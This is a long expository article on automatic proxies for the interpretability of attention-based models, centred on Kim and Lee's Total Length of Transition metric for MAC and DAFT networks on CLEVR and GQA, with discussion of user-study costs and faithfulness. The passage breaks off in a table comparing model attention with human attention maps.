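# Measuring the interpretability of attention-based models without user studies

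## Why people are asked, and what does not scale

Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a machine learning model works in general or why it gave a particular output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Because this definition refers to human understanding, the direct way to measure interpretability is a user study, an experiment in which people use or judge a model's explanations. User studies are slow and cost money, so researchers have also proposed proxies, scores that a computer can calculate without new participants.

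Many of these proxies concern attention, a component that assigns a weight to every part of a model's input. Attention is the core of the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Its weights are easy to inspect, but inspecting them doesn't necessarily help a person understand the model.

### Attention and attention maps

A neural network that reads a sentence turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. To give an output it has to combine these vectors, and attention combines them in unequal shares. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, proposed the following form for machine translation. The network gives each position j a score eⱼ, converts the scores into attention weights αⱼ, and adds up the vectors hⱼ in those proportions:

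c = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The exponential function keeps every weight above zero, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. The result c is the summary that the next part of the network receives.

Suppose a model classifies the review "the plot was dull" as positive or negative, and gives the four words scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.72, 1 and 20.09, totaling 24.8. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81, so the vector at "dull" gets about four fifths of the weight in the summary. An attention map shows these weights over the words, usually as shading, with "dull" dark, "plot" pale and the other two words almost white. For a model that takes images as input, the shading covers regions of the image.

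Readers can easily take such a map for an explanation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for English sentences and their French translations to see which English positions counted for more in producing each French word. The model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the map paired "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European". Anyone who knows both languages can see that this is right. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of the design. They had inspected the maps of individual attention heads (parallel attention calculations within one layer) and found many that seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*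 (2026), attention maps appealed to people partly because they link word to word and resemble the way people read, whereas the internal states of recurrent networks are opaque.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) dispute the usual inference from attention maps. In their example, the map highlights the word "waste" in a negative film review, and the reader concludes that "waste" made the model call the review negative.

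Even before any experiment, there are reasons to be cautious about reading attention weights as explanations. The vector at the position of "dull" also carries information about other words. In the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, each vector carries information about the whole sentence, especially the nearby words, so a weight of 0.81 applies to a position and its surroundings. A Transformer also produces many attention maps. The encoder that Vaswani and colleagues describe has six layers with eight heads each, so it produces 48 maps for one sentence before the model has written a word, and nothing in the design marks one of them as the explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) discusses a question-answering model that put its greatest weight on "garden" in "John travelled to the garden", and calls interpreting such weights as importance "abstract and ill-defined".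 *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), an overview, still lists the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation among the open research questions.

### Three levels of evaluation

Some systems, such as those that sort postal codes or place advertisements, don't need to be interpretable, according to Doshi-Velez and Kim, because mistakes do little harm or long use has given people grounds to trust the system. They argue that interpretability is needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For example, a developer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a bank that forbids its loan model to discriminate against certain groups can still miss a bias that no one thought of. A program could check a fully specified goal, but when the specification is incomplete, a person has to examine the model's reasoning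 and notice what is wrong. An explanation is good only if it lets that person do so.

They distinguish three levels at which a researcher can test this.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and researchers measure the quality of the diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to include a baseline of how well people do with explanations written by other people. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but is also the most expensive, because it takes specialists' time.

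Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. This makes the pool of participants larger and lowers the cost of each one. The method suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best when they have only a few seconds.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher picks a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of input features a model uses, and treats it as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. This involves no participants, so the researcher doesn't have to pay wages or wait for ethics approval.

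Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate for a class of models that researchers have already validated with people. If experiments have shown that readers follow shallow decision trees better than deep ones, depth is a fair way to compare two new trees. Without those experiments, a difference in depth does not show that one tree is easier to follow. They also allow proxies when a method is not yet mature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. They give sparsity as an example of the trouble with unvalidated proxies. A "sparse" model can be one that uses few features or one that refers to few typical examples, and counting does not show which of the two a person understands better. To meet their condition for attention, someone would have to show that people who see attention maps understand the model better, and that maps with better scores help them more. The inspections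 by Bahdanau and colleagues and by Vaswani and colleagues did not test this, since the people looking at the maps had built the models.

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 606 papers published at twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, one in five evaluated it with users. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning single examples that look convincing and that the researchers may have picked for that reason.

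### The tasks people do

The simplest task is the forced choice. Participants see two explanations and pick the better one. This measures preference, and it takes little time.

In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches that output, even if the output itself is wrong. The literature uses the name "counterfactual simulation" for two different tasks. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants see an input, an output and an explanation, and state how the input would have to change for the model to give another, desired output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), by Hase and Bansal, the experimenter changes the input, and participants predict the model's new output. The later version has become the usual one; *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, defines the task this way.

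A participant might predict correctly without an explanation, so Hase and Bansal measured accuracy before and after participants saw explanations and took the difference as the effect. With more than 2,100 responses, they could detect that LIME, a method that explains one output by fitting a simple model around it, improved both kinds of simulation on tabular data. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much an explanation helped with counterfactual simulation. Studies that ask people only what they like, including forced-choice studies, may therefore fail to measure whether explanations help. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar case from the literature, in which users preferred and trusted one of two decision aids more but performed significantly better with the other.

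### Plausibility, faithfulness, simulatability

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what made the model give its output. Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's output using the explanation.

The film review above can show how they differ. If model A calls "the plot was dull" negative because of the word "dull", and the map shades "dull", then the map is plausible and faithful. A reader who has seen it will correctly expect the model to call "the plot was clever" positive.

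Schuff and colleagues use a thought experiment that keeps the map but replaces the model. Model B labels every review of fewer than five words negative, whatever the words are. The map is as plausible as before, but it is no longer faithful. Forward simulation does not reveal this, because the reader sees "dull" shaded, predicts "negative" and is right. Counterfactual simulation does reveal it, because the reader again expects "the plot was clever" to be labelled positive, and model B labels it negative. A faithful explanation of model B would be "four words, therefore negative". It would make the model perfectly predictable for short reviews, but most people would find it absurd as a judgement on a film.

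*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, concludes that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also object to evaluating faithfulness by measuring how well users do their work. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though none of the heatmaps reflected the model's reasoning.

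*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with a human reader or a language model as the predictor. This view contradicts the previous one less than it seems to, because the two concern different tasks. Users of the imagined system decide whether the model is right, so they need only a signal of its accuracy. In a simulation task they have to predict what the model will do, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation among the ways of testing faithfulness. But model B passed forward simulation with an unfaithful map. The strength of a simulation result as evidence of faithfulness depends on whether the test inputs are ones where a wrong account of the model leads to a wrong prediction.

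### CLEVR and GQA

Much of the work on attention and step-by-step reasoning uses visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset of 100,000 computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains three to ten objects, which are cubes, spheres or cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A program used 90 families of templates to write nearly a million questions about the scenes, such as "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" Every question comes with the sequence of operations that leads to its answer, and every image comes with a list of its objects and their positions. The validation set, which researchers use to compare models, has 149,991 questions.

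Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, applied the approach to photographs. GQA has 113,018 photographs and 22,669,678 questions, such as "Is there any milk in the bowl to the left of the apple?". Most tomatoes in real photographs are red, for example, and a model can use such regularities to guess answers without looking at the picture. Hudson and Manning therefore reduced the questions to a balanced set of 1.7 million in which guessing works less often. They also published a score named "plausibility", which measures whether an answer makes sense (a purple apple does not) and is unrelated to the plausibility of explanations.

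Some models for these datasets answer a question in several reasoning steps, attending to the input and then updating an internal memory in each one. MAC, a well-known network of this type that Hudson and Manning had published a year earlier, reached its best reported accuracy on CLEVR with 12 steps. In each step it calculates one set of weights over the words of the question and another over the regions of the image, so a single answer produces 24 attention maps.

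### The claim that user studies cannot scale

In *Learning Dynamics of Attention*, Kim and Lee (2019) accept that, in principle, only a user study can measure interpretability. But they say user studies cannot scale to datasets like CLEVR and GQA, so they offer a proxy instead.

User studies scale poorly if people have to look at everything. With 150,000 validation questions, three raters per question and 20 seconds per rating, evaluating one model would take 2,500 hours. At 15 dollars an hour, that would cost 37,500 dollars, and the next model would cost the same again. Twenty seconds is also a low estimate if raters have 24 maps to look at.

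However, people only need to rate a random sample of the questions. For a sample of n questions, the 95 percent margin of error of a proportion is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n). With 400 questions that is 4.9 percentage points, and the size of the dataset hardly matters. If three raters spend 20 seconds each on every question, the work takes a little under seven hours in total and costs 100 dollars at the same wage. Johnson and colleagues, who created CLEVR, used a random sample of 5,500 questions to measure how well people answer them, and took a majority vote of three workers on each. Hudson and Manning, who created GQA, did the same kind of test with 4,000 questions and five answers to each. That comes to 16,500 and 20,000 human answers, far more than the 400-question sample requires. Both tests measured how well people answer the questions, not how well they understand a model, but the logistics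 are much the same.

The small sample is only enough to estimate the share of this dataset on which people predict this model correctly. Answering finer questions increases the rating time again. The figures below still assume three raters and 20 seconds.

| Aim | Questions rated | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One model, every CLEVR validation question | 150,000 | 2,500 |
| One model, to within 5 points | 400 | 6.7 |
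| Ten models, each to within 5 points | 4,000 | 67 |
| Two models, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference | about 3,140 | 52 |
| One model, to within 5 points in each of CLEVR's 90 question families | 36,000 | 600 |

The models' accuracy creates a further difficulty. According to figures collected by Kim and Lee, MAC answers 98.9 percent of CLEVR questions correctly and people answer 92.6 percent correctly. If both rates hold on the same questions, a participant who ignores the attention maps and just answers the question will match the model at least 91 percent of the time. Forward simulation on 400 random questions would then measure almost nothing about the maps, since the model gets only four or five of them wrong. The experimenter would have to choose questions on which the model fails, about 1,650 in the validation set, or alter the images and use counterfactual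 simulation. Random samples work better on GQA, where Hudson and Manning report 54.1 percent for MAC and 89.3 percent for people, so a participant who knows the right answer cannot assume the model will give it.

The scaling problem is therefore narrower than Kim and Lee state. A user study cannot score every question, which a developer would want when looking for cases in which a map misleads. User studies also become expensive when there are many models to compare, as there usually are. Kim and Lee trained two types of model five times each for every number of reasoning steps, which makes ten models per number of steps. User studies are impossible to use during training, when a computer adjusts the model in many small steps and needs a score after each one. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model for 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each, and a seven-hour study after every step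 would take about 700,000 hours. Nauta and colleagues consider training the most promising use of automatic scores, because a model could then learn to be both accurate and interpretable.

Nauta and colleagues collect several objections to user studies from the literature that are unrelated to scale: results are seldom replicable or even comparable, crowdsourcing platforms pay their workers badly, and participants favour simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that are closer to what the network does. The last objection is serious for forced choices and ratings. It is less serious for simulation, where participants' answers are scored against the model's actual output, so an appealing but wrong explanation lowers their scores.

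The results also depend on who takes part, which the margin of error above does not cover because it allows only for the choice of questions. Schuff and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation can be judged only for a particular group of people. A heatmap that helps a developer may be useless to a customer. Even within one group, people misread heatmaps. Schuff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which the length of a word distorted how important readers thought it was from its shading. Seven hours of crowdsourced answers measure how well crowd workers understand a model, so a hospital that wants to know how well its doctors understand it would have to ask them.

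### Rank correlation

A proxy for people's understanding of a model is valid to the degree that it tracks that understanding. To check this, a researcher runs a user study on several explanation methods, calculates the proxy for the same methods and compares the results. The two sets of results have different units, such as a percentage of correct predictions and an abstract score, so researchers often compare only how the methods rank in each.

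Rank correlation expresses how closely two rankings agree as a number from -1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Kendall's tau, a common version, counts the pairs of items that both measures put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. If people rank three methods A, B, C and the proxy ranks them A, C, B, the two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

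Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, so a proxy that ranks them at random has a one in six chance (17 percent) of matching the human order and getting a tau of 1. Researchers commonly want the probability of such a match to be below 5 percent before they rule out luck. With four methods it is one in 24, just under that threshold, and with five it is one in 120, or less than 1 percent.

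The number of items matters in the same way when the items are words. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau to compare attention weights with another measure of each word's importance, based on how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. For film reviews averaging 179 words, the mean tau was 0.37, and the correlation was statistically significant in nearly every review. For single sentences averaging 19 words, the mean tau was about as high, at 0.38 to 0.40, but the correlation was significant in fewer than 60% of them.

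The ranking of methods from a user study is itself an estimate. If participants predict the model correctly on 70, 73 and 76 percent of 400 questions per method, each figure has a margin of error of more than 4 points, and repeating the study could easily swap two adjacent methods. Checking a proxy properly requires more than three methods and many questions on each, so the first researcher to validate one must still carry out much of the human testing that the proxy was meant to avoid.

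## Total Length of Transition: scoring how much attention moves

Kim and Lee's proxy, Total Length of Transition (TLT), adds up how much a model's attention map changes from one reasoning step to the next. They take a lower total as a sign that the model is more interpretable. They introduced the score together with a modified MAC network in which attention moves gradually, and this network scores lower than the original.

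### How the MAC network answers a question

MAC stands for "memory, attention and composition". Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, built the network as a chain of identical cells, each of which carries out one reasoning step. Before the first step, the network converts the question into one vector per word and the image into a 14 × 14 grid of vectors, which gives it 196 image regions to attend to. Each cell then does three things:

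1. The control unit attends to the words. The resulting summary, the control vector, represents what this step should look for.
2. The read unit attends to the image regions, using the control vector and the memory from the previous step.
3. The write unit combines the read unit's result with the previous memory to form a new memory.

After the last step, a classifier uses the question and the final memory to choose one of 28 possible answers.

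In one of Hudson and Manning's examples, the question is about a purple cylinder identified only by its position relative to other objects. The network attends to a tiny blue block in the first step, to the sphere in front of the block in the second and to the purple cylinder in the third. It needs its memory for this because it must locate the block before it can find the sphere in front of it.

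Hudson and Manning found that accuracy improved significantly as the number of steps increased to eight. They tested accuracy more thoroughly than interpretability, for which their evidence consists of example attention maps. When they replaced the control vector with a single vector for the whole question, accuracy on CLEVR fell from 98.9 to 80.7 percent. The network therefore needs its attention over the words, but this doesn't show that a person can follow that attention.

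### DAFT: attention that moves continuously

According to Kim and Lee, the published code for MAC calculates each step's attention over the words without using the previous step's control vector. Attention can therefore jump to the other end of the question and back. Kim and Lee show this with the question "Are there more green blocks than shiny cubes?". In a MAC network with 12 steps, the most heavily weighted word was first "cubes", then "there", "green", "than", "green", "shiny", "green", "shiny" and "green".

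Their modification is called Dynamics of Attention for Focus Transition (DAFT). At each moment, the network calculates how fast the words' attention scores, from which it derives the weights, are changing. If a(t) is the list of scores at time t, then

da/dt = f(a(t), t)

where f is a small learned function that also takes the question and its word vectors as inputs. This is a differential equation: it gives the rate of change, and the network gets the next scores by starting from the current ones and adding up the changes in between:

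a(t+1) = a(t) + ∫ f(a(u), u) du, with u running from t to t+1

All scores start at zero, so every word starts with the same weight. DAFT changes only how the cell calculates attention over the words, which affects attention over the image through the control vector.

A computer can only approximate the integral. The simplest solver, Euler's method, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the interval. For training, Kim and Lee used the Dormand-Prince method, an adaptive solver that takes shorter steps where the rate changes quickly. Because the scores are continuous in time, Kim and Lee can draw an attention map for any moment between two reasoning steps.

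Continuous scores don't guarantee small changes in the weights, because the exponential function magnifies differences. If two words both score 0, each gets half the weight, but raising one score to 3 gives that word 95 percent. Even so, the DAFT network's attention moved much less in the example. Its most heavily weighted words were "are", "shiny", "cubes" and "green", in that order.

### The argument from short descriptions

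Kim and Lee motivate the score with the question "What color is the cube nearest to the cylinder?", asked about an image in which all the cubes are brown. A literal solution finds the cylinder, then the nearest cube, and reports that cube's colour, but looking at any cube would be enough. Kim and Lee call a model's reasoning ineffective if it refers to facts the question does not require, even if the answer is correct. They wanted to measure how closely a model keeps to the information it needs.

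Kim and Lee use the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen formulated in 1978. It holds that the best hypothesis about some data is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. They treat a model's sequence of attention maps as a program for answering the question and prefer short programs.

Kim and Lee cite research on perception to connect short descriptions with interpretability. Hochberg and McAlister (1953) proposed a quantitative account of what makes a figure look "good", and Feldman (2009, 2016) wrote about the simplicity principle, the idea that people tend to perceive things in the way that has the simplest description. Kim and Lee conclude from this that more compressed descriptions are more interpretable. They also cite brain research by Vendetti and Bunge (2014) for the claim that human focus changes continuously, and therefore make the network's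 attention do the same.

This argument has gaps. The perception research is about how people see figures, and it did not test whether they can work out what a model is doing from its attention maps. A short account of a model may also leave out something people need to understand it.

The amount of movement is also a poor measure of description length. Suppose attention rests on one word of an eight-word question for all 12 steps. TLT is 0, but it takes 3 bits to specify which of the eight words it is (log₂ 8 = 3). Kim and Lee mention in a footnote that their score resembles an established code length, a sum of negative logarithms of probabilities, but they replace the logarithms, which make the original a length in bits, with a measure of difference between maps.

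The cube example is also unusual for CLEVR, the dataset Kim and Lee used for most of their tests. They explain in an appendix that CLEVR's creators used the complete list of objects in each scene to remove redundant solutions of this kind. A lower TLT on CLEVR is therefore very unlikely to come from skipping steps like the one in the cube example. Such skipping is possible in GQA, where redundancy remains because its creators had only approximate descriptions of the photographs, but Kim and Lee do not report separate scores for GQA's redundant questions.

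### How to calculate the score

One simple way to measure the length of a sequence of attention maps is to list the most heavily weighted word at each step, leaving out repetitions, and count the words. In the example about blocks and cubes, this gives a length of nine for MAC and four for DAFT. But this method ignores all the other weights. If two words have weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and the weights swap, the list grows by one word even though the attention has barely changed.

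Kim and Lee therefore use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of weights are by comparing each with the average of the two. If pₜ(s) is the attention weight of word s at step t, the length of the transition from step t to step t+1 is

LT(t) = ½ Σₛ [ pₜ(s) log₂ (2pₜ(s) / (pₜ(s) + pₜ₊₁(s))) + pₜ₊₁(s) log₂ (2pₜ₊₁(s) / (pₜ(s) + pₜ₊₁(s))) ]

where a term with a weight of zero counts as zero. TLT is the sum of these lengths:

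TLT = LT(1) + LT(2) + … + LT(T − 1)

for a model with T steps. Each transition scores between 0, for identical maps, and 1, for maps that have no word in common, so the total is at most T − 1.

If attention in a two-word question moves entirely from the first word to the second, the weights change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Each word contributes 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 to the sum, so the sum is 2 and half of it is 1, the maximum.

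If the weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), the first word contributes 0.5 × log₂(1/1.5) + 1 × log₂(2/1.5), or −0.29 + 0.42. The second contributes 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5. The sum is 0.62, and half of that is 0.31, so narrowing attention from two words to one counts as about a third of a complete move.

### Results on CLEVR and GQA

Kim and Lee trained both networks with various numbers of steps between 2 and 30, using five random seeds (starting points for training) for each combination. They measured accuracy and TLT on CLEVR's validation questions. For networks with four steps, they also compared several solvers without retraining and timed how long each network took to answer a batch of 64 questions.

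| Network with four steps | Accuracy (%) | TLT | Time (ms) | Time relative to MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.6 ± 0.2 | 2.06 ± 0.15 | 153.7 | 1.00 |
| DAFT, Euler | 98.7 ± 0.2 | 1.76 ± 0.07 | 167.9 | 1.09 |
| DAFT, Runge-Kutta (fixed steps) | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 1.62 ± 0.06 | 189.7 | 1.23 |
| DAFT, Dormand-Prince (adaptive) | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 1.62 ± 0.06 | 365.5 | 2.37 |

DAFT lowers TLT by about a fifth at nearly the same accuracy. It takes 2.37 times as long to run as MAC with the adaptive solver, but only 1.23 times as long with the Runge-Kutta solver, which gives the same accuracy and TLT. Most of the extra running time is therefore avoidable after training.

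DAFT was more accurate than MAC with two to six steps, and the two were roughly equal with more. Kim and Lee say that DAFT matches MAC with a third of the steps, because DAFT reaches 98.9 percent accuracy with four steps and Hudson and Manning reported the same accuracy for MAC with 12. But in Kim and Lee's own experiments both models reached 99.0 percent with eight steps, so on those figures DAFT saves at most half of the steps.

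As the number of steps grows, MAC's TLT keeps rising, whereas DAFT's stays roughly the same. Accuracy barely changes beyond eight steps, so this is good evidence that some of MAC's additional movement is superfluous, which is part of what Kim and Lee wanted to detect.

TLT was highest for questions that ask the network to compare numbers or attributes and lowest for those that ask for an attribute of one object. The order of the question types was the same for both networks, DAFT and MAC. When Kim and Lee reduced the number of steps from four to two, accuracy on the attribute questions fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent for DAFT and from 99.6 to 97.5 percent for MAC, while accuracy on the other types dropped significantly. TLT thus seems to reflect how many steps a type of question needs. That makes it a plausible measure of question complexity, but it doesn't show whether people can follow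 the attention maps.

On GQA, both networks had much lower TLT than on CLEVR, and accuracy hardly depended on the number of steps. Kim and Lee take the low scores as confirmation that GQA's questions are less complex. But both networks also get many more of these questions wrong, and many of the training runs passed 54 percent accuracy and then fell back. A network that guesses from a few words can also have a low TLT, so a low score alone doesn't show whether a question was easy or the network failed to work through it.

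Kim and Lee also tried adding TLT to MAC's training loss, so that the network would learn to be accurate and to move its attention less. This significantly reduced performance at every weighting they tried. In another variant, each step added a single change to the previous attention scores, as in Euler's method. Accuracy again fell significantly, and attention made nearly all its transitions in the last few steps.

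The failure matters because Nauta and colleagues thought automatic scores were most promising for training. A likely reason for the failure is that the easiest way to lower TLT is to keep attention still, but most of these questions require it to move.

### From less movement to interpretability

Kim and Lee did not run a user study. Apart from the perception research, their only evidence that less movement helps people is example maps. In the example about blocks and cubes, DAFT attends to "shiny cubes" and "more green blocks" once each, and in that order with all five training seeds. MAC returns to the same words several times, and its order varies from seed to seed. The DAFT maps do look easier to read, but TLT does not measure the features that make them so.

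Someone could show this by shuffling the words of the question under the map in the same way at every step, so that, for example, the weight of "cubes" always appears at "there". This would break up the phrases and make the map useless to a reader, but TLT would stay the same because the formula treats all words alike. Reversing the order of the steps also leaves TLT unchanged, even though a reader needs to know the order to follow the network from the block to the sphere and then to the cylinder.

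A network that attends only to "than" for all 12 steps has a TLT of 0, the best possible score. So does a network that always gives every word the same weight. A measure meant to detect the use of irrelevant information should penalize both. To do that, it would have to account for which words or image regions the network attends to.

Kim and Lee also argue that a model with a low TLT is more likely to produce consistent maps across seeds, because a low TLT limits how much its attention can change. But this limit applies only within one network. If one network attends to "green" at every step and another attends to "cubes", both have a TLT of 0 even though their maps have nothing in common.

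Kim and Lee's paper appeared at NeurIPS 2019, which publishes its reviews. One reviewer asked how the method would handle questions like "Are there equal number of cubes and spheres?". A person would find the cubes, then the spheres, and then compare the counts, so attention should jump between them. If only the words "cubes" and "spheres" have weights, attending to one and then the other gives the sequence (1, 0), (0, 1), which has a TLT of 1. If the network instead splits its attention equally between the words at both steps, TLT is 0, although a reader can no longer tell which objects it is dealing with at each step. The reviewer also objected to the lack of human studies and was still not completely convinced by TLT after reading Kim and Lee's reply.

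It is also unclear whether less movement is more human-like. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) compares people's eye movements with models' attention and finds that human attention follows the sequence of reasoning operations a question requires. The attention of multi-step models, including compositional attention, does not follow that sequence and largely misses the image regions that matter for the early operations.

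#### Gradual movement and the formula

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is not a true distance, because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. In the two-word question, moving directly from (1, 0) to (0, 1) scores 1, but stopping at (0.5, 0.5) on the way gives two transitions of 0.31 each, or 0.62 in total. Dividing the same move into more parts lowers the score further.

The square root of the divergence, by contrast, is a true distance. The last column of the table below shows the sum of the square roots of the transitions.

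| Equal parts of the move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | TLT | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.24 |

Gradual movement therefore lowers TLT even if attention starts and ends in the same places. DAFT is designed to move attention gradually, so some of its advantage over MAC may come from the formula alone. It's unclear how much, because Kim and Lee report only the plain divergence. The example in which DAFT visits four words and MAC nine suggests that the routes really do differ too, but it is only one question. Recalculating both networks' scores with square roots would show how much of the advantage comes from the formula, without any new training.

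The meta-reviewer, who summed up the reviewers' discussion of Kim and Lee's paper, accepts that "less jumpy" attention should generally be easier to interpret but asks Kim and Lee to clarify the connection. The meta-reviewer also describes TLT as a useful measure for "evaluating stability of attention over time". This description fits the evidence better than "interpretability" does, although the formula also counts a gradual move as more stable than an abrupt one of the same size.

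### Later use and related scores

Other researchers do not appear to have adopted TLT. Kakao, where Kim and Lee worked, archived its *DAFT* code repository on GitHub in January 2024. The repository had attracted 33 stars (user bookmarks). A second NeurIPS reviewer had predicted the main obstacle, writing that TLT works only for models like MAC and that such models were unlikely to remain the most advanced.

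Researchers still measure how attention moves, but they disagree about whether more movement is better. *LaRe* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that attends to an image again in each of four rounds of internal reasoning before it writes an answer. Its score, Visual Attention Entropy Drift, is the average change in the entropy of the attention weights from one round to the next. Entropy measures how widely the weights are spread. LaRe scored 0.31 on 200 test questions, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for two earlier models. Ma and colleagues consider a higher score better because it indicates that the model actually returns to the image, whereas Kim and Lee would have counted most such movement against a model.

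The entropy score has its own weakness. If attention moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the weights are equally concentrated before and after, so entropy doesn't change and the move scores 0, whereas TLT gives it the maximum. Ma and colleagues detect such moves with a second measure, which compares the five most heavily weighted image regions in successive rounds. On a scale where 0 means the same five regions and 1 means five different ones, LaRe scored 0.42 and the earlier models scored 0.08 and 0.05.

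They also checked whether attention was merely shifting at random. LaRe's average entropy was lower than that of the other two models, so its attention was concentrated in each round. This rules out diffuse noise but not sharp jumps between irrelevant regions, which would also combine low entropy with a large change in the top five.

*EvalQReason* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence and four other measures to compare a language model's output probabilities in adjacent reasoning steps, then uses the results to predict whether the reasoning is reliable. This use of the divergence involves neither attention nor readers.

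### Applying TLT to a transformer

To calculate TLT for a Transformer, a researcher would first have to define a step. In MAC, a step is one round of attention to a fixed set of words. A Transformer that writes text calculates attention in every layer for every token (a word or part of a word), so a step could mean moving to the next layer or to the next token. The two choices measure different things. The vectors change from layer to layer, so the same weight at the same position may refer to different information.

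The text grows with each token, so each new map covers one more position than the last. A researcher could give the missing position a weight of zero in the earlier map, or limit the comparison to the question and the image. Longer answers can also score higher. A MAC network with 12 steps can score at most 11, but an answer of 1,000 tokens can score up to 999, so only an average per step would allow a fair comparison.

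Averaging the heads in each layer before calculating TLT can hide movement. Suppose one head moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while another moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Calculating TLT for each head and averaging the results gives 1. Averaging the maps first gives (0.5, 0.5) both times, so TLT is 0. Ma and colleagues average the weights over all heads before they calculate their score, so it would not count movements that cancel out in this way. Keeping the heads separate avoids the problem, but it works only for comparisons from token to token, not layer to layer, because a head in one layer has no counterpart in the next.

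Heads also differ in how much they attend to the image. In *VAPOR*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded the share of attention that went to the image for every head, layer and generated token in four runs of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles images and text. Heads gave the image at least half of their attention in only 0.34 to 2.58 percent of cases, and which heads did so varied from step to step. For at least 90 percent of heads, the average share was lower in the last quarter of the answer than in the first.

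If TLT is limited to the image, the researcher has to rescale each map's weights to sum to 1 before comparing two maps. A head that gives 1 percent of its attention to the image would then count as much as one that gives it 90 percent, even though changes in the first head's map hardly affect the model's output. Weighting each transition by the image's share of attention would correct for this.

Su and colleagues also provide some evidence that steadier attention can be useful. Their method reuses a head's previous result for the image until the head's estimated attention to the image is high enough or the stored result is too old, then recalculates it. Average accuracy rose by 0.43 to 0.85 percentage points, and the models generated text 1.11 to 1.21 times as fast. As with DAFT, though, nobody has tested whether the steadier maps help a person predict what the model will do.

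## Comparing attention with where people look and what a question is about

Total Length of Transition measures how far attention moves but not what it lands on. Other proxies compare an attention map with a record of the parts of the input that matter for the task. The record can come from people's attention while they do the task, or from annotations of what each question refers to. People have to create this record, but a computer can then score any number of models against it. Such a score measures interpretability only if people understand a model better when it attends to the same things they would.

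### Unblurring images

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, gave crowd workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer. The workers rubbed the image with the mouse to sharpen it. They had to sharpen as little as possible, but enough for someone else to answer the question. The sharpened regions make up the human attention map. The dataset, VQA-HAT, contains maps from about 800 workers for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

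Das and colleagues also tried withholding the answer, but workers then tended to stop too early. Someone counting players in a sports photograph might find two, answer "2" and never uncover the third. To compare the versions of the task, the researchers had a second group of people answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. This group was 78.7 percent accurate with maps from workers who knew the answer and 75.2 percent with maps from workers who did not. Accuracy with the original photographs was 80.0 percent, so the better maps contain nearly everything a person needs to answer the questions.

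To compare a model's attention with these maps, Das and colleagues scaled both to a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the 196 cells in each by attention and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They tested two question-answering networks of the time and a saliency model, which predicts where people look when they view an image without a question. They also made a map that always highlights the center of the image. People often sharpened the center too, so Das and colleagues repeated the comparison without the human maps that correlated positively with the central map.

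| Map compared with the human maps | All validation questions | Without center-biased human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
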